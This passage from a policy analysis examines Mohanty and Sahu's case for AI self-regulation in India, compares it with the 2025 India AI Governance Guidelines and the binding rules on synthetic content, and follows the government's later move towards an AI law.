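Interviewees described five weaknesses in the state: too little technical expertise, late or unclear guidance, inadequate investigative powers, inconsistent enforcement and poor complaint procedures. Mohanty and Sahu treat these as reasons to hold off on new AI rules.

But the argument for waiting relies on existing laws, and the same weaknesses hamper their enforcement. For example, an authority that cannot inspect a hiring algorithm under a new AI rule would have the same problem under the disability act. The best reply is that new duties would further burden a stretched bureaucracy, while a period of self-regulation would give it time to recruit and learn. Mohanty and Sahu recommend using that time to set up an AI Safety Institute for research and testing, and to either strengthen MeitY or create a separate regulator.

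However, officials generally need legislation, not just time, to gain investigative powers, so on this point the capacity argument favours a new law. Self-regulation also depends on the state to some extent. Mohanty's later paper observes that companies feel more pressure to follow voluntary standards from MeitY or the Reserve Bank of India, which can issue binding rules, than from the Telecom Engineering Centre.

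### The rejection of co-regulation

Many of the experts consulted for the Carnegie paper said India urgently needed co-regulation. They thought it would hold companies to account better than self-regulation and might be the most effective way to handle high-risk uses. Mohanty and Sahu nevertheless recommend against using it for AI until it has "been proven to work in other domains".

"India's Advance on AI Regulation" gives three reasons for caution about co-regulation. First, people confuse it with self-regulation, and many bodies described as self-regulatory are under strict government oversight. Second, past schemes had structural faults, including conflicts of interest, financial dependence and a government unwilling to give up authority. Third, the government had rejected several proposals from the online gaming industry, which left that industry without a working system.

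These are serious problems, but Mohanty and Sahu do not hold self-regulation to the same standard. They recommend it for AI at once, although some of their interviewees said that the industry's guidelines on generative AI had failed. Digital advertising is a precedent in its favour, but other precedents count against it. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, cites corruption in the now defunct Medical Council of India and the Satyam and Nirav Modi scandals as failures of industry-led oversight. Malhotra was criticising the government's later policy, but the objection also applies to the Carnegie paper.

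The international record of self-regulation is also discouraging. Malhotra describes a 2024 MIT Technology Review assessment of AI companies' pledges to the White House, which found more testing and watermarking but little progress on consumer protection or the use of personal data without consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines voluntary commitments by leading AI laboratories, including the White House pledges. It rates them as failing on four of its six measures of governance and strained on the other two, partly because companies report on themselves and can revise their promises without anyone else's agreement.

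Mohanty and Sahu can reasonably defend trying self-regulation first for low-risk uses, because a voluntary code is easy to abandon if it fails, while a badly designed regulatory body may survive for years and keep competitors out of the market. This argument is weaker for high-risk uses, where people could be harmed before a failed code is replaced and where the experts most wanted government oversight.

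### The roadmap and its deadline

Mohanty and Sahu turn their argument into a plan with seven steps:

1. Study the capabilities, risks and benefits of AI, with reports from government agencies on their own sectors.
2. Classify risks by evidence of harm and identify high-risk uses, with a committee of ministries or of Parliament to coordinate the work.
3. Look for gaps in existing law, using the three-way test.
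4. Encourage self-regulation through voluntary commitments on safety and testing, misinformation, privacy and security, and through codes for particular industries.
5. Give the government legal powers to specify which companies a rule covers, and to create rights and duties if there is evidence of market failure.
6. Divide responsibility across government. Sectoral regulators would lead, MeitY would set minimum requirements, and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat would coordinate.
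7. Consult a wide range of experts on issues such as bias, privacy, security and copyright.

The recommended period of self-regulation would have ended between May and November 2025, counting from publication. Mohanty and Sahu do not say what companies would have to achieve by then, or what result would count as failure. Participants in a voluntary scheme need not share information, so officials might know little more at the deadline than at the start. But the period matches the time one legal expert proposed for applying existing laws to AI, so the government could have had a gap analysis ready by the end of it.

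The fifth step is the most important and the least developed. The case for waiting is much stronger if the government can act quickly once harm appears. But Parliament would have to give the government the power to do so, either by amending the IT Act or passing a new law, so the plan for self-regulation includes significant legislation. Mohanty and Sahu could fairly answer that a short enabling amendment is easier to pass than a comprehensive AI act. If Parliament did not pass it, however, India would have self-regulation without the government powers needed to back it up.

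The powers would also be very broad, since the government could impose duties on "any class of entities". Mohanty and Sahu do not specify how much evidence the government would need or who would judge it. Lawyers had objected in March 2024 that MeitY lacked the authority to require permission for AI models, and a loosely drafted enabling law could give it that authority. *India's AI Policy Landscape* finds that the country's existing policies similarly define the state's discretion more firmly than the safeguards on it.

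### How Mohanty developed the idea

Mohanty expanded the case for self-regulation in the later paper, written for the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. According to CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*, a senior MeitY official spoke at the paper's launch on 15 April 2025, and participants then discussed how to put voluntary commitments into practice.

Mohanty sets five conditions for calling a scheme self-regulation. Companies must be free to join or stay out, and the rules must not be enforceable in court. Companies that break the rules must face no civil or criminal penalties, though an industry body may expel them. The rules must be flexible enough to suit different businesses, and government and civil society should take part alongside industry.

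The paper also addresses why companies would join and how anyone would check on them, two gaps in the Carnegie proposal. Besides public contracts, the government could offer grants or access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. Start-ups would need simple software tools to help them comply. Companies could publish transparency reports or seek certification from independent auditors, and parliamentary committees could question them. Mohanty thinks it is too early to set up a self-regulatory organisation for AI, partly because such bodies can end up controlling who enters a market.

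In filling those gaps, Mohanty moves closer to co-regulation, the model that the Carnegie paper rejected. The later paper recommends that the government initiate voluntary codes, help draft them, settle disputes between companies and endorse the result. The Carnegie paper treats government development or endorsement of standards as co-regulation. Mohanty still calls this approach "self-regulation" because joining is voluntary and the codes have no legal force, but the government's unwillingness to give up authority could cause problems for it too.

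The purpose of self-regulation also changed. In November 2024, it was a "starting point" that would let regulators learn before they introduced other measures. Five months later, Mohanty wrote that it should not be considered "a precursor to binding rules" but a comprehensive approach in its own right. The later paper still reports an understanding that the government will legislate if voluntary efforts fail, but its recommendations do not include the limit of six to twelve months.

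## What India did after the paper appeared

In the year after the Carnegie paper came out, the Indian government settled on a policy close to the one Mohanty and Sahu had recommended. The following year, it began moving towards an AI law, which they had advised against for the time being.

### From a draft report to the 2025 Guidelines

In January 2025 MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for public comment. The subcommittee proposed a body to coordinate AI policy between ministries, a technical secretariat, a database of AI incidents, and voluntary commitments by industry. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, trade associations, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions.

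Later that month the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI Safety Institute as part of the IndiaAI Mission. The institute is meant to do research, safety testing and training, and to cooperate with similar institutes abroad, which closely resembles what Mohanty and Sahu had in mind. They had also wanted stronger enforcement. The institute can advise regulators and draft standards, but enforcement stays with the existing authorities.

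In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to review the comments and write the final text. Mohanty was one of its eleven members. The chair, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, and two other members had served on the earlier subcommittee. MeitY released the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh et al., 2025) on 5 November 2025. The committee did not report what it had changed in response to the comments, or how many of them had favoured a law.

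The Guidelines, which are not binding, set out seven principles, adapted from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, and an action plan for government. One principle, "Innovation over Restraint", is that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all else being equal. The committee also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. MeitY had briefly imposed a requirement of this kind in March 2024.

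### How closely the Guidelines match the paper

| Subject | Carnegie paper, November 2024 | 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | No comprehensive law for now | No separate law needed on the current assessment of risks |
| Main risks | Malicious uses, discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control | The same five, plus national security |
| Evidence | Classify risks by evidence of harm | Develop an Indian risk framework based on evidence of harm |
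| Voluntary measures | Commitments and industry codes for at least six to twelve months | Codes, standards and audits, some of which may become mandatory as the industry matures |
| Platform definitions | Update the IT Act to reflect the AI value chain | Amend the IT Act to clarify the duties and liability of developers, deployers and users |
| Coordination | Sectoral regulators lead, MeitY sets minimum requirements, and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat coordinates | Sectoral regulators lead, MeitY provides guidance, and a new AI Governance Group coordinates |

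The committee placed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons under the sixth risk, national security. This category is less new than it appears, because Mohanty and Sahu had mentioned national security under both systemic risks and loss of control, but listing it separately makes it harder to overlook.

The Guidelines match the paper less closely on timing. Mohanty and Sahu's period of self-regulation would have ended by November 2025, but the Guidelines began an organised voluntary approach. The committee still saw an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review of existing law, the gap analysis that the paper had recommended a year earlier. It listed that analysis as a short-term task and new laws as a long-term one, but set no dates for either.

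Both documents also cover the government's own use of AI only briefly. The committee recommended training officials to buy and use AI responsibly, but it did not address facial recognition in public services, which an activist had raised with Mohanty and Sahu.

### Did the paper influence the Guidelines?

The committee cited the Carnegie paper as the source for its list of risks. It also reused some of the paper's text in an annex to the Guidelines. Mohanty and Sahu had drawn up a table of six harms and the existing statutes that could apply to each. The annex repeats all six in almost the same words, with the same statutes, and adds a seventh entry on trading in securities. Both tables misname the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act as the "Prevention of Children from Sexual Offences Act".

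A shared error like this is strong evidence of copying, which is unsurprising since the two documents share an author, but much weaker evidence that the paper changed government policy. Vaishnaw had rejected an AI law in April 2023, and the subcommittee had a draft report before the paper appeared. Mohanty could also have made the same arguments inside the committee without publishing anything.

The endnotes also cite other committee members' work. Those on incident reporting cite Ravindran and Avinash Agarwal, a telecommunications official. Those on building legal rules into software cite the lawyer Rahul Matthan and iSPIRT, a technology think tank co-founded by another member, Sharad Sharma. The paper therefore seems to have been one of several sources that members already knew well. Its clearest contribution was the list of risks, since the committee named the paper as the source.

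The committee copied the entry on recruitment software without mentioning how many victims the entry's four statutes leave out. Yet it relied on the annex to support its view that existing laws can address many AI risks.

### What the Guidelines added

The proposed AI Governance Group would be a small permanent body chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, and a separate expert committee would advise it. Its suggested members include the ministries of home and external affairs and regulators such as the Reserve Bank. They don't include either of the two offices that Mohanty and Sahu wanted in charge because of their "cross-agency mandate and strong leadership". The Adviser has more scientific expertise than those offices and was already coordinating AI policy, but may find it harder to settle a dispute between powerful ministries.

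The committee also put much more emphasis on what it called a "techno-legal" approach, which means designing software to enforce legal rules automatically. Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system first used in finance that shares a person's data only when a digital token records their consent. The committee thought a version for AI training could make the use of personal data easier to audit. It acknowledged that privacy tools can reduce a model's performance, and that this one would do little to control what happens after training.

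This approach suits rules that a computer can check, such as a requirement to obtain consent, better than rules that require judgement. For example, software can measure whether a recruitment tool rejects more women than men, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is justified.

The incident database would supply some of the evidence of harm that the Carnegie paper called for. Individuals, companies and regulators would report incidents to local databases in a standard format, and a national system would collect the reports. Companies could report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of penalties. That should encourage reporting, but the database would still miss harms that nobody has noticed.

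Finally, the committee proposed graded liability, under which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk and the care it had taken. A developer that had tested a medical model thoroughly might bear less responsibility than a hospital that used it for a purpose the developer had warned against. The committee also considered whether chatbots have safe harbour, which is uncertain. An intermediary keeps its immunity only if it does not initiate a transmission, select who receives it or modify its contents. The committee therefore thought that many systems that generate or modify content would not qualify. This reading is sensible, but only a court or an amendment can settle the question.

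### Binding rules on synthetic content

India issued its first binding rules aimed specifically at AI-generated content under the existing IT Act. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the Guidelines, MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules to cover "synthetically generated information". It issued the final version on 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect ten days later.

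The amendments cover audio, images and video created or altered by computer to appear real. Services that let people make such content must label it prominently and attach permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social networks must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check. MeitY dropped the draft's proposal that a label cover at least a tenth of an image. It also cut the time for removing unlawful content, synthetic or not, after a court order or official notice from 36 hours to three.

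The labelling rules fit the Carnegie paper's approach, since Mohanty and Sahu had listed deepfakes among the problems that a clarification or targeted amendment could solve. The rules also turned part of the March 2024 advisory into enforceable law. But the government moved faster than the drafting committee had suggested. The committee wanted experts to develop and rigorously test standards for authenticating content, and it warned that malicious actors can get around watermarks. Labels will probably work better for content from ordinary users than for content from fraudsters, who have good reason to remove them. The three-hour limit may do more to stop a harmful video from spreading, though it gives companies little time to question a mistaken order.

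### The turn towards a law

At the launch of the Guidelines, IT Secretary S. Krishnan said that India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation" (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025, *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines*). The government repeated this position on 19 December 2025, when it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a single law across all sectors was not needed at that stage.

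By the following summer, Krishnan sounded more open to a new law. On 3 July 2026 the Secretary said that new rules under existing laws had dealt with the initial concerns about AI, but that the government now felt it might need to go further. "We may need to make a new law," Krishnan told reporters at a cybersecurity event, according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. Krishnan gave no timetable but said "the time is getting right".

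On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. It would cover safety, retraining workers, inclusion and limits on harm, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). The minister still maintained that a law alone could not regulate AI and also called for technical solutions. *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (IANS, 2026) reported that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks. The government could still have been planning something close to the Guidelines then, with a few binding duties added.

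Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI rapidly but proposed no specific duties for them and did not explain what had prompted the change, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported that the consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks".

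The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, about a month after the original deadline. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which also mentioned global concerns over AI and encryption. A day earlier, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that they were restricting access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Such news may give the ministry good reason to reconsider its proposals. But it had also promised a draft of the Digital India Act for June 2023 and never published one, so the delay may not lead to a better text.

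### Law or continued restraint?

Critics of the Guidelines mostly doubt whether companies will follow them. Malhotra, who pointed to earlier failures of industry-led oversight in India, is the most sceptical. Subimal Bhattacharjee is more sympathetic and thinks the participatory approach could suit developing countries. But in *India's New AI Guidelines*, Bhattacharjee considers the Guidelines' flexibility both a strength and a potential limitation, and expects their success to depend on how the government implements them.

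The committee itself accepted that voluntary frameworks lack legal force. It relied instead on measures such as transparency reports, monitoring by competitors and hearings before parliamentary committees, which put pressure on companies that care about their reputation in India. A law could also bind companies that do not, and give investigators access to their systems.

Defenders of restraint argue that India has more to gain from using AI than from regulating it early. Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, said in December 2025 that the country's approach was rooted in adoption and public benefit rather than "fear-driven regulation" (The Tribune, *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation*, 2025). Chaudhuri commented on a draft of the Carnegie paper, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, the government can act quickly under existing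 powers. In July 2026 Krishnan said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people misused them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. It did not need an AI law to do that, although it acted only after videos of stranded e-rickshaws had spread online.

Foreign experience supports a comprehensive law less than it seemed to in 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu compared nine jurisdictions. They listed Canada, Australia and Brazil as discussing binding rules. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that still needed the lower house's approval. Japan, which they classed as self-regulating, adopted an AI law in May 2025, but its guidelines remain non-binding. In the United States, President Trump revoked the main executive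 order they had cited. The European Union kept its AI Act, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems. China added rules on labelling AI-generated content, while Britain and Singapore were still relying mainly on principles and voluntary frameworks in late 2025, according to the Guidelines. The drafting committee also reused the paper's description of the Canadian bill and added that Canada's Parliament was still reviewing it, although the bill had lapsed ten months earlier. South Korea, which was not among the nine, adopted an AI law enforced by fines.

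India also has to decide what a law would regulate. The Guidelines favour governing the uses of AI through sectoral regulators, not regulating the underlying technology. Mohanty had noted in April 2025 that people still disagreed about whether to classify the risks of models, applications or both. MeitY's explanation for the delay suggests that it is giving more weight to models. If a model can find weaknesses in encryption, rules on how banks and hospitals use AI will not stop someone else from using that model to attack them.

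India would find it difficult to regulate the models themselves, because foreign companies develop the most capable ones. It could set conditions for offering them to Indian users, as MeitY tried to do in March 2024, but that would not stop an attacker abroad from using them. Vaishnaw seemed to recognise the problem on 23 October, when he urged the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.
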